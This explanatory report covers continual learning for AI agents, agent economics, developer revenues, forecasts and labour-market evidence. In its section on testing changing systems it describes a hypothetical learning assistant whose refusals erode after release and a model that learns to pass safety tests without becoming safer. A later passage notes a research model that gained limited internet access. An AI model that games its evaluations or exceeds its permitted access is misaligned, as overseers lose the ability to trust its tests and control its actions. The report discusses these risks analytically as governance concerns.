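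The assumptions produce much of this gap. Sytsma acknowledges that faster growth in Agent World is unsurprising, since the size of the human population limits growth in Tool World by definition. Tool World also seems to understate the benefits of tools, because it lets them speed up research but not directly help other workers, such as a bookkeeper who could code invoices twice as fast with them. Agent World assumes that developers have solved the safety problems, that the transition costs nothing, and that no political backlash slows it down. The result is better read as an upper limit on what autonomy could add than as a forecast.

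The model is more informative about what the gap depends on. The number of agents that a unit of computing could support mattered most, so the cost of running an agent matters more than almost anything else. The model also has a threshold in the share of researchers who are agents. When that share was above 90 per cent, annual growth was over 15 percentage points higher than in Tool World by 2045, but a share between 10 and 50 per cent made little difference. Arithmetic helps to explain this. If agents are a share s of all researchers, the total number of researchers is 1 / (1 − s) times the number of people, which is twice the number of people at 50 per cent and ten times at 90 per cent.

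Sytsma estimates that bringing Agent World forward by one year could be worth around 60 per cent of a year's output. That would be an enormous incentive for a country, but the estimate is a much weaker guide to a company's incentive, because the model doesn't divide the gains between developers, their customers and everyone else.

### Gains that are not wage savings

Current wages are not a strict ceiling on the market for agents, because some of an agent's value would come from work that nobody does now. A bookkeeper who notices a $15 overcharge may rightly ignore it if disputing it would take her half an hour. An agent that could pursue it for 50 cents would recover the money without saving any wages.

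*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, is about such gains more generally. It starts from the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that firms do so many things in-house partly because using a market has transaction costs, such as finding out prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. An agent could ask for dozens of quotes at once, compare them, book the best one and follow up for months. If that became cheap, a firm might buy services it now provides for itself, and people might attempt things that never seemed worth the trouble.

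Agents would probably appear first in markets where people already use intermediaries or matching websites, such as property, jobs and freelance work. Customers might accept an agent whose decisions were slightly worse than their own if it saved them enough effort.

How well an agent does this depends on how much it knows about the person it works for. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house with buying one. A seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, which is easy to explain. A buyer has many more preferences and may not be aware of all of them. An agent might notice that its client keeps choosing houses with large windows near parks, though she has never mentioned either. Noticing this takes several encounters and some memory of them, so an agent that learned would have a clear advantage in buying a house but not much of one in selling.

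Gains to individual users don't necessarily benefit everybody. Software has made applying for jobs so easy that many firms now report several times as many applications as in earlier years. Each applicant has a reason to send more, but employers then have to sort through them, perhaps with agents of their own. Developers could earn money from both applicants and employers without making the market work any better. Shahidi and colleagues also admit that it is unclear how much people will pay for agents, even if the reasons for wanting one are obvious.

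### What customers pay so far

The largest market for agents so far is programming. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, reports that two companies share 70 per cent of this spending, or nearly $24 billion. The market hardly existed two years earlier. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, reports in *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) that the annualised revenue of Anthropic's Claude Code (its current rate of sales extended over a full year) rose from about $2.5 billion in February 2026 to more than $14 billion in June. By August 10, Claude Code's growth over the previous four weeks had slowed to 5.2 per cent, while OpenAI's Codex had grown by 20.8 per cent. Even at 5.2 per cent every four weeks, Claude Code would nearly double in size in a year.

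These sums are large, but they don't distinguish assistance from replacement. An engineer who directs five coding agents still draws a salary, and her employer may think of the agents as expensive tools. The revenue also doesn't show whether customers employ fewer engineers than they otherwise would.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on November 2 ahead of a planned stock-market listing, also makes it possible to look at the costs. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, report these results for the whole company:

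| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

A year earlier, quarterly revenue had been $1.4 billion. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones, and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

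The net loss for the quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but it is a poor measure of whether the business works. Most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares, because the notes rose in value along with the company. The Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of the $104 billion net loss for the first nine months to the same charge. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the company profitable, citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

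In 2025, Anthropic's operating loss was about $1.75 for every dollar of revenue. Its revenue that year was nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), and its operating loss was more than $8 billion, according to Almazora's *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026, the operating loss had fallen to about three cents per dollar of revenue.

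Anthropic's future spending is harder to judge. By November, the company had committed to spending about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure over the next two decades. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. According to the Associated Press, $70 billion is due within twelve months, which is slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate and doesn't include salaries. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it can comfortably meet the first payments. The later ones make sense only if revenue keeps growing fast for years.

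Rijo reports that about 250 customers each brought in over $10 million in the past year, and that net revenue retention was about 900 per cent, meaning that existing customers were spending on average nine times as much as a year earlier. The products they bought learn mainly through stored notes. This is good evidence that AI which does substantial work can earn a great deal, but it doesn't show how much more customers would pay for an agent that learned as an employee does, because nobody sells one yet.

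### Who would keep the gains

A large saving for customers may leave only a small profit for developers. If an agent that can replace a bookkeeper paid $60,000 a year costs $5,000 a year to run, a developer without competitors might charge $40,000. But if another company offers an equally good agent, the two will undercut each other until the price is not far above $5,000, and most of the saving will go to the firms that use the agents, or to those firms' own customers. Brunicki made a similar objection to Anthropic's $30 trillion figure, that cheaper products built on open models could take much of the market.

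There are signs of this pressure, but it is modest so far. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, though revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Customers also don't always want the best model. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) cites July figures from the payments company Ramp, in which Fable 5, the expensive top model, accounted for 8.0 per cent of spending on Anthropic's models, compared with 28.0 per cent for the older Opus 4.8.

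Learning could protect developers from some of this competition. If an agent has spent a year in a firm's accounts department, a new agent at the same price is a worse product, even if its underlying model is just as good. But rivals would therefore have reason to discount the first year heavily to win customers who would later find it hard to leave, and those discounts might use up much of the profit they expected to make. A developer would do best if it had a learning agent well before anyone else and customers couldn't take their agents' notes to a competitor.

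Another objection is that today's wages overstate what AI labour would earn, because a large new supply of workers would lower them. Under the production function in RAND's model, if agents doubled the effective workforce while capital and technology stayed the same, pay for a given amount of work would fall by 22 per cent (2^(−0.35) ≈ 0.78). If they increased it tenfold, pay would fall by 55 per cent. A developer therefore can't estimate its revenue by multiplying the number of agents it could run by a current salary.

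Total spending on labour could still grow. In this model, people and agents together always receive 65 per cent of output, and a tenfold workforce would produce about 4.5 times as much. More capital and better technology would also push pay back up over time. Spending on individual occupations might fall, however. Firms need only so much bookkeeping, so if its price fell by 90 per cent, they would probably spend less on it in total. People who accepted lower pay would also become cheaper alternatives to the agents.

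Then there are the costs of computing and checking. Suppose a firm gives each assignment to an agent first, checks the result and has a person redo the failures. Let a be the cost of running the agent, v the cost of checking, p the agent's success rate and w the cost of having a person do the assignment. The firm saves money only if

a + v < p × w

Claude Opus 5's one-try success rate in *Continual Learning Exam* is 42.2 per cent. At that rate, if a person's time for an assignment costs $100 and the agent costs $2, the firm saves money only if checking costs less than about $40. The cost of computing hardly matters here. If checking takes half as long as doing the assignment, the firm would lose money even with a free agent. At a success rate of 90 per cent, with the agent at $2 and the same cost of checking, it would save $38 on each assignment.

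## Whether the profit motive will produce these capabilities soon

An agent that succeeded nine times out of ten would save firms money, and its developer could keep part of the saving. That is a good reason to build one, but someone still has to work out how. Patel's example of how long that can take was the two years from GPT-4 to o1. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that the two years included having the idea and committing to it. He estimated that the full version took about four months once OpenAI knew the idea worked.

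Money speeds up engineering more reliably than it produces the underlying ideas. Drugmakers had Covid-19 vaccines in use within about a year of the outbreak, but they were drawing on decades of earlier biology. Google began its driverless-car project in 2009, but the public could not hail one of its driverless taxis until 2020, despite clear demand. Physicists have worked on fusion power since the 1950s, but no power station sells electricity from it yet.

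Most specialists think nobody has yet found the idea that would make continual learning work. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* argues that large gains would take an innovation far less predictable than the one behind reasoning models. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, listed continual learning among the things agents lacked and expected the problems to take about a decade to solve, according to a quotation Simon Willison published in October 2025. He has also said the field is "three or four or five" big papers away. Both estimates could be right, since nobody knows when the papers will come. The programmer Vitalik Buterin thinks limits of this kind hold until someone finds a "magic trick", and then disappear.

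Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that a system that learns on the job would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, identify the problem it was facing, and learn the answer without overwriting old memories. He thought Google's Nested Learning, an earlier design with the same lead author as the sleep framework, probably just made a model forget a little less. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic was much more hopeful and predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. With less than a month of that year left, released products still learn mainly through stored notes.

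### How large an advance is missing

Scott Alexander argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) that AGI could arrive soon even if language models alone can never become AGI, because the missing advance might be a modest addition to existing technology. AGI will very likely use neural networks, and probably deep learning (training networks with many layers), so it would build on much of today's technology.

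To estimate the wait, Alexander used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about as long again. In its usual mathematical form, the probability that the next advance of a given size arrives within x years is

P(wait ≤ x) = x / (t + x)

where t is the time since the last one. The probability is a half when x = t and a quarter when x = t/3. Alexander calculated the waits for advances as big as the transformer-based language model and as modern deep learning. The table applies the same formula to two smaller advances on his list and to the problem of catastrophic forgetting.

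| Starting point | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years |
| Transformer-based language models (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Discovery of catastrophic forgetting (1989) | 37 | 12 years | 37 years |

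The answer depends almost entirely on the starting point. 1989 is a defensible choice, because the next advance as big as the transformer might have nothing to do with learning on the job. But for most of the 37 years since, hardly anyone had a commercial reason to work on forgetting, so those years probably shouldn't count in full. Alexander makes the related point that growth in the number of researchers has tended to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. His calculation is a good argument against certainty that AGI is far away, but it is much less useful for predicting when continual learning will arrive.

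He also considers the time between an invention and its full use. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the computing power now exists. That reasoning seems right for a method that suits existing chips. But a design like Google's sleep framework changes the architecture, so a developer would still have to train a new model.

Alexander also thinks the leading companies won't risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep getting better. If that improvement stopped, he expects they would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already had. The profit motive could therefore delay continual learning for as long as scaling keeps improving the models.

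### Companies that bet on continual learning

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, started Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed to try a different approach. Sutton thinks current deep learning needs "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking", according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. The founders start from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is too large for any model to learn in advance. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, their agent would learn from its own experience without storing or replaying old data. They eventually want an agent with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

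Their first research post is about IDBD, a method that gives each weight its own step size and adjusts that size with experience. The toy network for train tickets shows why this could help. If its training alternates between client trips and ordinary ones, the corrections to w₁ keep reversing direction while those to w₂ all go the same way, so IDBD would shrink the step size for w₁ and enlarge the one for w₂. With a step size of 0 for w₁ and 1 for w₂, a single client trip would take the network from its starting weights to w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, which is right for every ticket. Sutton and Javed reported that a version for neural networks picked out real patterns where standard training fitted the noise, though that is still a long way from learning a job.

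In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Nichols (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital* that Sequoia also co-led a funding round for the lab. Javed announced the round in November, and the amount is undisclosed.

Sequoia has also backed Ineffable Intelligence, the London company of David Silver, who led work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe the company's goal as a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own experience, without pre-training.

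Other start-ups have published the size of their rounds:

- Adaption Labs, founded by Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy, raised $50 million for cheaper models that adapt to individual tasks, as Fortune (2026) reported in February.
- NeoCognition raised $40 million in April. The Next Web's *NeoCognition raises $40M seed to build AI agents that specialise through experience* gives its founder Yu Su's view that current agents complete tasks as intended only half the time. The press release from NeoCognition (2026) names the chief executive of Intel among the backers.
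- Noeri raised $110 million in November for company AI systems that improve over time, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve*.

These three rounds come to $200 million, a little more than Anthropic's revenue for one average day in the third quarter. The total leaves out Oak Lab, Ineffable Intelligence and all research inside the large companies, so it greatly understates the effort. The investments show that some well-informed people think the problem can be solved and that solving it would be profitable. They are poor evidence of when that will happen, because venture capitalists expect most of their bets to fail. If Sutton and Silver are right that a learner has to be built from scratch, more is missing than Alexander's argument implies.

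### What the large companies' spending shows

Patel took the large companies' heavy spending on particular skills as a sign that they have no general learner. He added that a company that expected to automate AI research soon would not need to teach its models a consultant's PowerPoint skills first. He also quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, who compared paying doctors and other experts billions of dollars for worked examples to building earlier expert systems, for which programmers wrote experts' rules into software by hand. The need for so much expert help had moved Millidge slightly towards longer timelines.

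Patel accepted that it makes sense to teach models in advance to use browsers and other common tools, but he thought people underrated how much of a job is specific to one workplace. At a dinner, a biologist told him that her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembled one. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because nobody would build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task.

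Greenblatt had already offered a different explanation in reply to Patel's June 2025 essay. He argued that AI at that time could not match what a software engineer could do in three hours, usually because it was a bad agent or confused, so companies had easier gains to make elsewhere. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* attributes a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025 to better training environments, which fits this account.

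Both explanations lead one to expect heavy spending on environments today, so the spending itself favours neither. They differ in what should come next:

- If Patel is right, the hundredth skill should cost almost as much to teach as the tenth, and models should stay weak at anything nobody trained them for. A company that turned its full attention to continual learning would struggle for years.
- If Greenblatt is right, models should need fewer and fewer examples to pick up a new skill. Once environments brought smaller gains, companies would move people and computing power to learning from real work, and usable results would follow fairly soon.

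Greenblatt was probably right about the easier gains. Between August 2025 and November 2026, METR's time horizon for the leading models rose from about two hours to a working week, with no published breakthrough in continual learning. But this does not show that continual learning will be easy to achieve once companies make it a priority. Greenblatt expected companies to automate AI research before their models could match the best people at learning on the job.

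### Whether there would be warning

Patel expects the public to see a "broken early version" of continual learning well before one that learns as well as a person, because companies have an incentive to release any innovation quickly. He compares this to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and which developers are still improving. In December 2025, he thought companies would probably release something they called continual learning during 2026, and that human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

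The memory and skill features in Claude Cowork and Codex could be considered a flawed early version of on-the-job learning, if saving notes counts as learning. His earlier essay gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Kokotajlo gave the same odds for the end of 2028, because he expected automated research to speed up the search for a way to do this.

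Patel's reasoning depends on companies selling what they invent. A company that used its first good learner only for its own research would give no such warning. It would also have a commercial reason for secrecy, since Patel expects rivals to work out how a new feature operates by playing with it, and to copy it soon after. Fast copying also makes uncertain research less attractive, because the company that pays for the failures has only a short time to profit from a success.

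### Why agents came first

Developers have wanted agents that learn for as long as they have wanted agents. AutoGPT had an external memory in the spring of 2023, and Reflexion and Voyager stored lessons that same year. By late 2026 agents were a large business, but continual learning still consisted mostly of taking notes.

One reason is that anyone with access to GPT-4 could build an agent, so thousands of people found out within weeks what went wrong. Leading developers keep their models' weights to themselves, so few outsiders can experiment with changing them.

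Feedback on learning is also much slower than feedback on coding. A set of tests can score an attempt to fix a bug in minutes, and a developer can run the same task a thousand times, but the value of a lesson learned on the job appears only in later work, perhaps at the end of the financial year. To train a model to learn like a bookkeeper, a developer might need to simulate her first six months in a thousand different firms. Even the short series of assignments in *Continual Learning Exam* took dozens of professionals to write.

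A developer can sell a better coding agent to every customer, but a lesson about one firm's landlord is useful only to that firm. Providers also save money by running many customers' requests through the same weights together, and they lose some of that saving if each customer has different weights. Storing lessons as notes avoids this problem, and the small average gain from adding reinforcement learning to stored records hardly justifies rebuilding a product.

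All this would change if agents became so reliable that their main remaining fault was failing to learn. Customers would then pay extra for agents that learn, and developers would have fewer easy improvements to sell them instead.

### Testing a system that changes

Even a method that worked might stay in the laboratory for a while, because safety tests are reliable only if the model people use is the one the testers examined. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change as it works. It refuses to write malware when tested. After release, users occasionally object to its refusals, some because they have a legitimate reason for the request. If the assistant learns to satisfy users, it gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked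 it. Its skills and its safety training are stored in the same weights, so further learning can overwrite either.

The initiative worries that a model under constant retesting would learn from the tests and get better at passing them without getting safer. A developer could avoid that by testing a frozen copy. The number of versions is a harder problem, because if 10,000 customers each had a model that changed every night, there would be 3.65 million versions a year to test. The initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state before retesting, logging what it has learned, and separating the parts that learn from the parts that keep it safe. It considers none of these ideas fully developed, though it also thinks continual learning at scale is still some way off.

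Notes are easier to control because a person can read a bad one and delete it. But an agent that has written a thousand rules for itself also differs somewhat from the system that the testers saw, even if its weights are frozen.

Customers may also hesitate to use agents that learn. A firm won't want its invoices to train weights that a competitor also uses, and a bank that checked an agent's work in March will want it to follow the same procedures in April. Private notes or a private adapter would address the worry about competitors. The wish for consistency does conflict with learning, since an agent can't improve without changing, but employers accept this in their staff. It is unclear how many customers would turn down a learning agent for these reasons.

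Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has raised the possibility of deliberately building AI without continual learning. In a February 2026 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, he said that fixed weights had made alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) easier, because every copy is the same agent. He said continual learning would bring new alignment problems, so one way to make AI safe might be to do without it, possibly under an international treaty. He was sceptical that countries would agree, but did not think the idea "dead on arrival". He also doubts that the capability is needed, which makes giving it up seem a smaller sacrifice. A competitor that thought it essential would see Anthropic's restraint as a chance to get ahead.

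### Calls to slow down

In July 2026, people in the industry began asking for ways to slow AI development more generally. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

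In November, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning the companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves.

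None of these calls is binding. The letter is a request, and Congress would have to pass Amodei's plan. Companies have voluntarily stopped work, but only briefly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

Even if it became law, the proposed 90-day wait would be modest. At the latest rate, the time horizon that METR measures doubles about every 110 days, so the wait would last less than one doubling. The rule is also designed for developers who build one model after another. If a model's weights changed every night, it would be unclear when to start counting, and lawmakers would have to define how much change makes a new model.

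## Whether agents can replace workers without learning on the job

A long wait for continual learning would matter less to employers if agents could take over their staff's work without it. Patel doubts that they can. In June 2025, he estimated that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped completely. He thought AI would take over many separate tasks but could not build up the knowledge of a workplace that makes a person useful there. For that reason he still paid a person to tidy his transcripts, though a model could do it. He also thought big companies had yet to rebuild their work around AI because it was hard to get humanlike labour out of the models. He rejected the common explanation that their managers were too stodgy.

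### How much of a job is the same everywhere

Trenton Bricken had said nearly the opposite on Patel's podcast. Building on a point by his colleague Sholto Douglas, he argued that white-collar tasks were valuable enough, and data on them easy enough to collect, for AI to automate them within five years even if progress stalled. Under their plan, a developer would gather examples of each task, train a model on them once, and sell it to every firm, so the model would not need to learn on the job.

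This could eliminate many jobs even if Patel is right that every firm needs someone who knows how it works. Suppose the amount of work is fixed, AI does a share f of it, and checking the AI's output takes a fraction c of the time the work used to take. The hours of labour the firm needs then fall by a share f × (1 − c). If c is 0.3, a loss of under 25 per cent, Patel's figure, means that AI does less than about 36 per cent of the work. If more than that share of office work is common to most firms and a model can do it, Patel's figure is too low, unless cheaper work leads firms to order more of it.

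Patel asked Dario Amodei this question in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei thought that existing methods might be enough. Training on a very wide range of tasks gives a model far broader knowledge than any employee has, and he thought this alone might make models better than people at everything. Learning within the context window also partly substitutes for experience, though he called it "a little weaker and a little short term". He noted that a person would need days or weeks to read a million words. He wasn't sure these methods would produce a "country of geniuses in a data center", but he expected them to go a large part of the way and bring in trillions of dollars in revenue. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two.

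Patel asked when a model could match a video editor who had worked on his show for six months. Amodei answered that the model would not need the six months. It would study past edits, earlier interviews and viewers' comments on them, and it would question Patel and his staff. He guessed that this was one to three years away and named unreliable computer use as one obstacle. His method should work for anything the past edits reveal, but it would be less effective at recovering why an editor tried something and dropped it, unless someone had kept a record.

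Zvi Mowshowitz thought the discussion assumed too much about how firms would use AI. In his 2025 reply to Patel, he expected them to build their work around what models can do rather than give up because a model didn't fit a job designed for a person. For example, an accounts department might have an agent code ordinary invoices and pass unusual ones to a supervisor.

Mowshowitz also thought people forget how much it costs to teach employees, many of whom are not worth their pay for years. He quoted a Claude model's estimate, which he found reasonable, that people spend one hour learning for every two hours working, and do a little less than half of that learning on the job. Hardly any firm has put comparable effort into teaching a model. That was sensible when a better model was likely to come out within months, but he expected the effort to become worthwhile if progress stalled.

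In his reply to Patel, Ryan Greenblatt also doubted that models of that time would automate white-collar work on a massive scale. But he blamed their general weakness as agents more than their failure to learn on the job. He expected developers to make up for slow learning with more practice environments, far more data than any person sees, and heavy computation where feedback is scarce.

Greenblatt's explanation implies that agents should often fail even at work that needs no knowledge of the firm. Freelance projects are a good test of this, because a client has to explain them to a stranger.

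### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, turned 240 such projects into a test of whether agents can do paid work from start to finish. It works as follows:

1. The researchers bought samples of past work, mostly from experienced freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. For each project they kept the brief, the input files and the product the freelancer had made.
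2. An agent receives the brief and the files and makes its own version.
3. Three evaluators compare it with the freelancer's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The majority decides.
4. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the agent's version is at least as good as the freelancer's.

The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

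In October 2025 the best of the six agents tested, Manus, passed 2.5 per cent of the projects. These made up only 1.2 per cent of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991), so they were cheaper than average. The later scores below come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Agent or model | Score published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% |
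| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The best score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, without any published breakthrough in continual learning. The agents' failures in 2025 help to explain this rise. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6 per cent of the agents' products, missing parts in 35.7 per cent and corrupted files in 17.6 per cent. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and in some sets of architectural drawings the house looked different from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when they had to look at it or try it out. A person could spot any of these faults without first spending six months at a firm. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best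 model for 3D design, hardware and motion, and says it verifies its own work, so it probably improved on these weaknesses.

Workplace knowledge hardly helps on the index. The researchers made sure that each brief and its files contained enough information to complete the project, and asked the freelancer for anything missing. They excluded projects that required talking to the client, such as tutoring, and jobs that required working in a team, such as project management. Employers could already hand the remaining projects to an outsider with written instructions. Work that is hard to hand over this way tends to go to permanent staff.

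An agent's success on these projects is therefore weak evidence against Patel, who never denied that models could do well-described tasks. The failures are more informative, because Fable 5.2 still falls short on 58.7 per cent of the projects and ignorance of the client's business can't explain many of those. Poor computer skills are not an obvious explanation either, since Fable 5.2 scored 89.3 per cent on part of a recent computer-use test. On this evidence, Greenblatt was right that agents fail at much work for reasons other than not having learned the job, and a year of rapid progress has reduced those failures but not eliminated them.

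AI models do better on GDPval, a test that OpenAI introduced in September 2025. It uses shorter pieces of office work from 44 occupations, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts in each occupation compare the model's version with a professional's without knowing which is which. The best model at launch matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons, and by March 2026 OpenAI reported 83.0 per cent for GPT-5.4. Mazeika and colleagues regard such results as a sign that AI can greatly help people with their work, but not as a measure of whether it can complete whole projects.

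GDPval also gives the model the information it needs, in reference files that come with each task. The model has one attempt and cannot ask questions or work through several drafts. OpenAI's researchers found that models did better when they had more context. One would expect this if background knowledge matters and a model can use it once somebody has written it down.

### Software engineering

Programmers write down more of their working knowledge than most people do, and AI has taken over a larger share of the work in software than in any other field. According to a securities filing from October 2026, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing code line by line.

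Amodei had warned in February against reading too much into this kind of figure. When he predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code, people took him to mean that companies would need 90 per cent fewer engineers. In the interview with Patel he set out the stages in between:

1. AI writes 90 per cent of the lines of code.
2. AI writes all of them, which he considers a big further step in productivity.
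3. AI does 90 per cent of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including setting up computing environments, testing features and writing memos.
4. AI does all the tasks that engineers do today, and engineers move on to managing and other higher-level work.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90 per cent.

Amodei expects the last stage to come. He said Anthropic had already reached the first stage by February, so the September figure can't show how far the company has moved since then. Patel objected that compilers, which translate code into instructions for a processor, have long written all the final instructions without putting programmers out of work.

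A rough calculation shows how AI could write nearly all the code and still have a modest effect. Suppose writing code takes up 30 per cent of an engineer's time, AI does 90 per cent of it, and checking takes 40 per cent as long as writing did. AI then does 27 per cent of the job, and the engineer's output rises by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − 0.27 + 0.4 × 0.27) ≈ 1.19

These numbers are invented, but the result is close to Amodei's estimate in February that coding models were speeding up work overall by 15 to 20 per cent, up from perhaps 5 per cent six months earlier.

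Outsiders have measured similar or lower figures. In a 2025 study by METR, experienced developers felt that AI had made them faster, but they took about 20 per cent longer with it than without. They were working on code they already knew well, where a person's accumulated knowledge is most useful. Lifland and colleagues report that in a new METR study, published in February 2026, developers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI.

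METR thought the newer figures were too low, because developers who found AI useful were less willing to join a study that would sometimes forbid it. If half of a group of 100 developers save 5 per cent of their time with AI and the other half save 50 per cent, the average saving is 27.5 per cent. If all of the first half but only ten of the second half take part, the study will find a saving of 12.5 per cent. Nobody knows how strong this effect was in METR's study. Timing one task at a time also works poorly for developers who leave several agents running and come back to them later.

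Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure in an internal survey in April 2026, averaging 4x for coding. Lifland and colleagues suspect that the employees overestimated, which seems likely because the developers in 2025 got even the direction of the effect wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo settled on about 2x in August. All these figures measure how much faster people work with AI, not whether a company needs fewer people.

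Amodei told Patel that when Anthropic's engineers complain about Claude, its unfamiliarity with the code and its not having worked at the company for a year are not high on the list. Patel thought software was a special case, because the code serves as an external memory that most jobs don't have. Amodei replied that this proved his point, because a new engineer may need six months to understand a large body of code, while the model had got what it needed by reading the code into its context window.

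Both seem to be right. Workplace knowledge matters in software too, but so much of it is in the files that a model can pick it up in minutes. How far this extends to other jobs depends on how much knowledge is already written down and how much more people could write down if they had a reason to. When Patel complained that a coding agent had undone a hard-won improvement, Mowshowitz suggested that the agent could leave a comment in the code explaining why the improvement is there, as a careful programmer would. A bookkeeper could also note beside a supplier's name that the supplier always invoices late. She would probably find it harder to write down everything that makes her suspicious of a changed bank account.

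### What has happened to jobs

If firms were already replacing office workers in large numbers, one might expect unemployment to rise. *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) reports that US unemployment fell to 4.03 per cent in November 2026, the lowest rate since January 2025. Payrolls also shrank by 6,000 that month, but Berger regards that as ordinary monthly noise. The unemployment rate would miss some kinds of replacement, though, because a graduate who wanted an accounts job and took one in a warehouse counts as employed.

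Layoffs are a more direct measure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with more than 1.5 million layoffs and dismissals nationwide in an ordinary month. The count includes only cuts that a company blamed on AI, and leaves out teams that shrink as people leave and vacancies that a firm never advertises. In June, Goldman separately estimated that AI's net effect was a loss of 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries.

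Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning it. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, a record, but only 1,265 in October. AI's ability to replace workers can't have fallen that much in five months, so the monthly figures must depend heavily on a few large announcements and on the reasons employers choose to give. Andy Challenger of the same firm has suggested that companies sometimes move the money for a job to AI even when AI doesn't do the work. A company that dismisses staff to pay for data centres, for example, has cut jobs because of AI without substituting AI for their labour.

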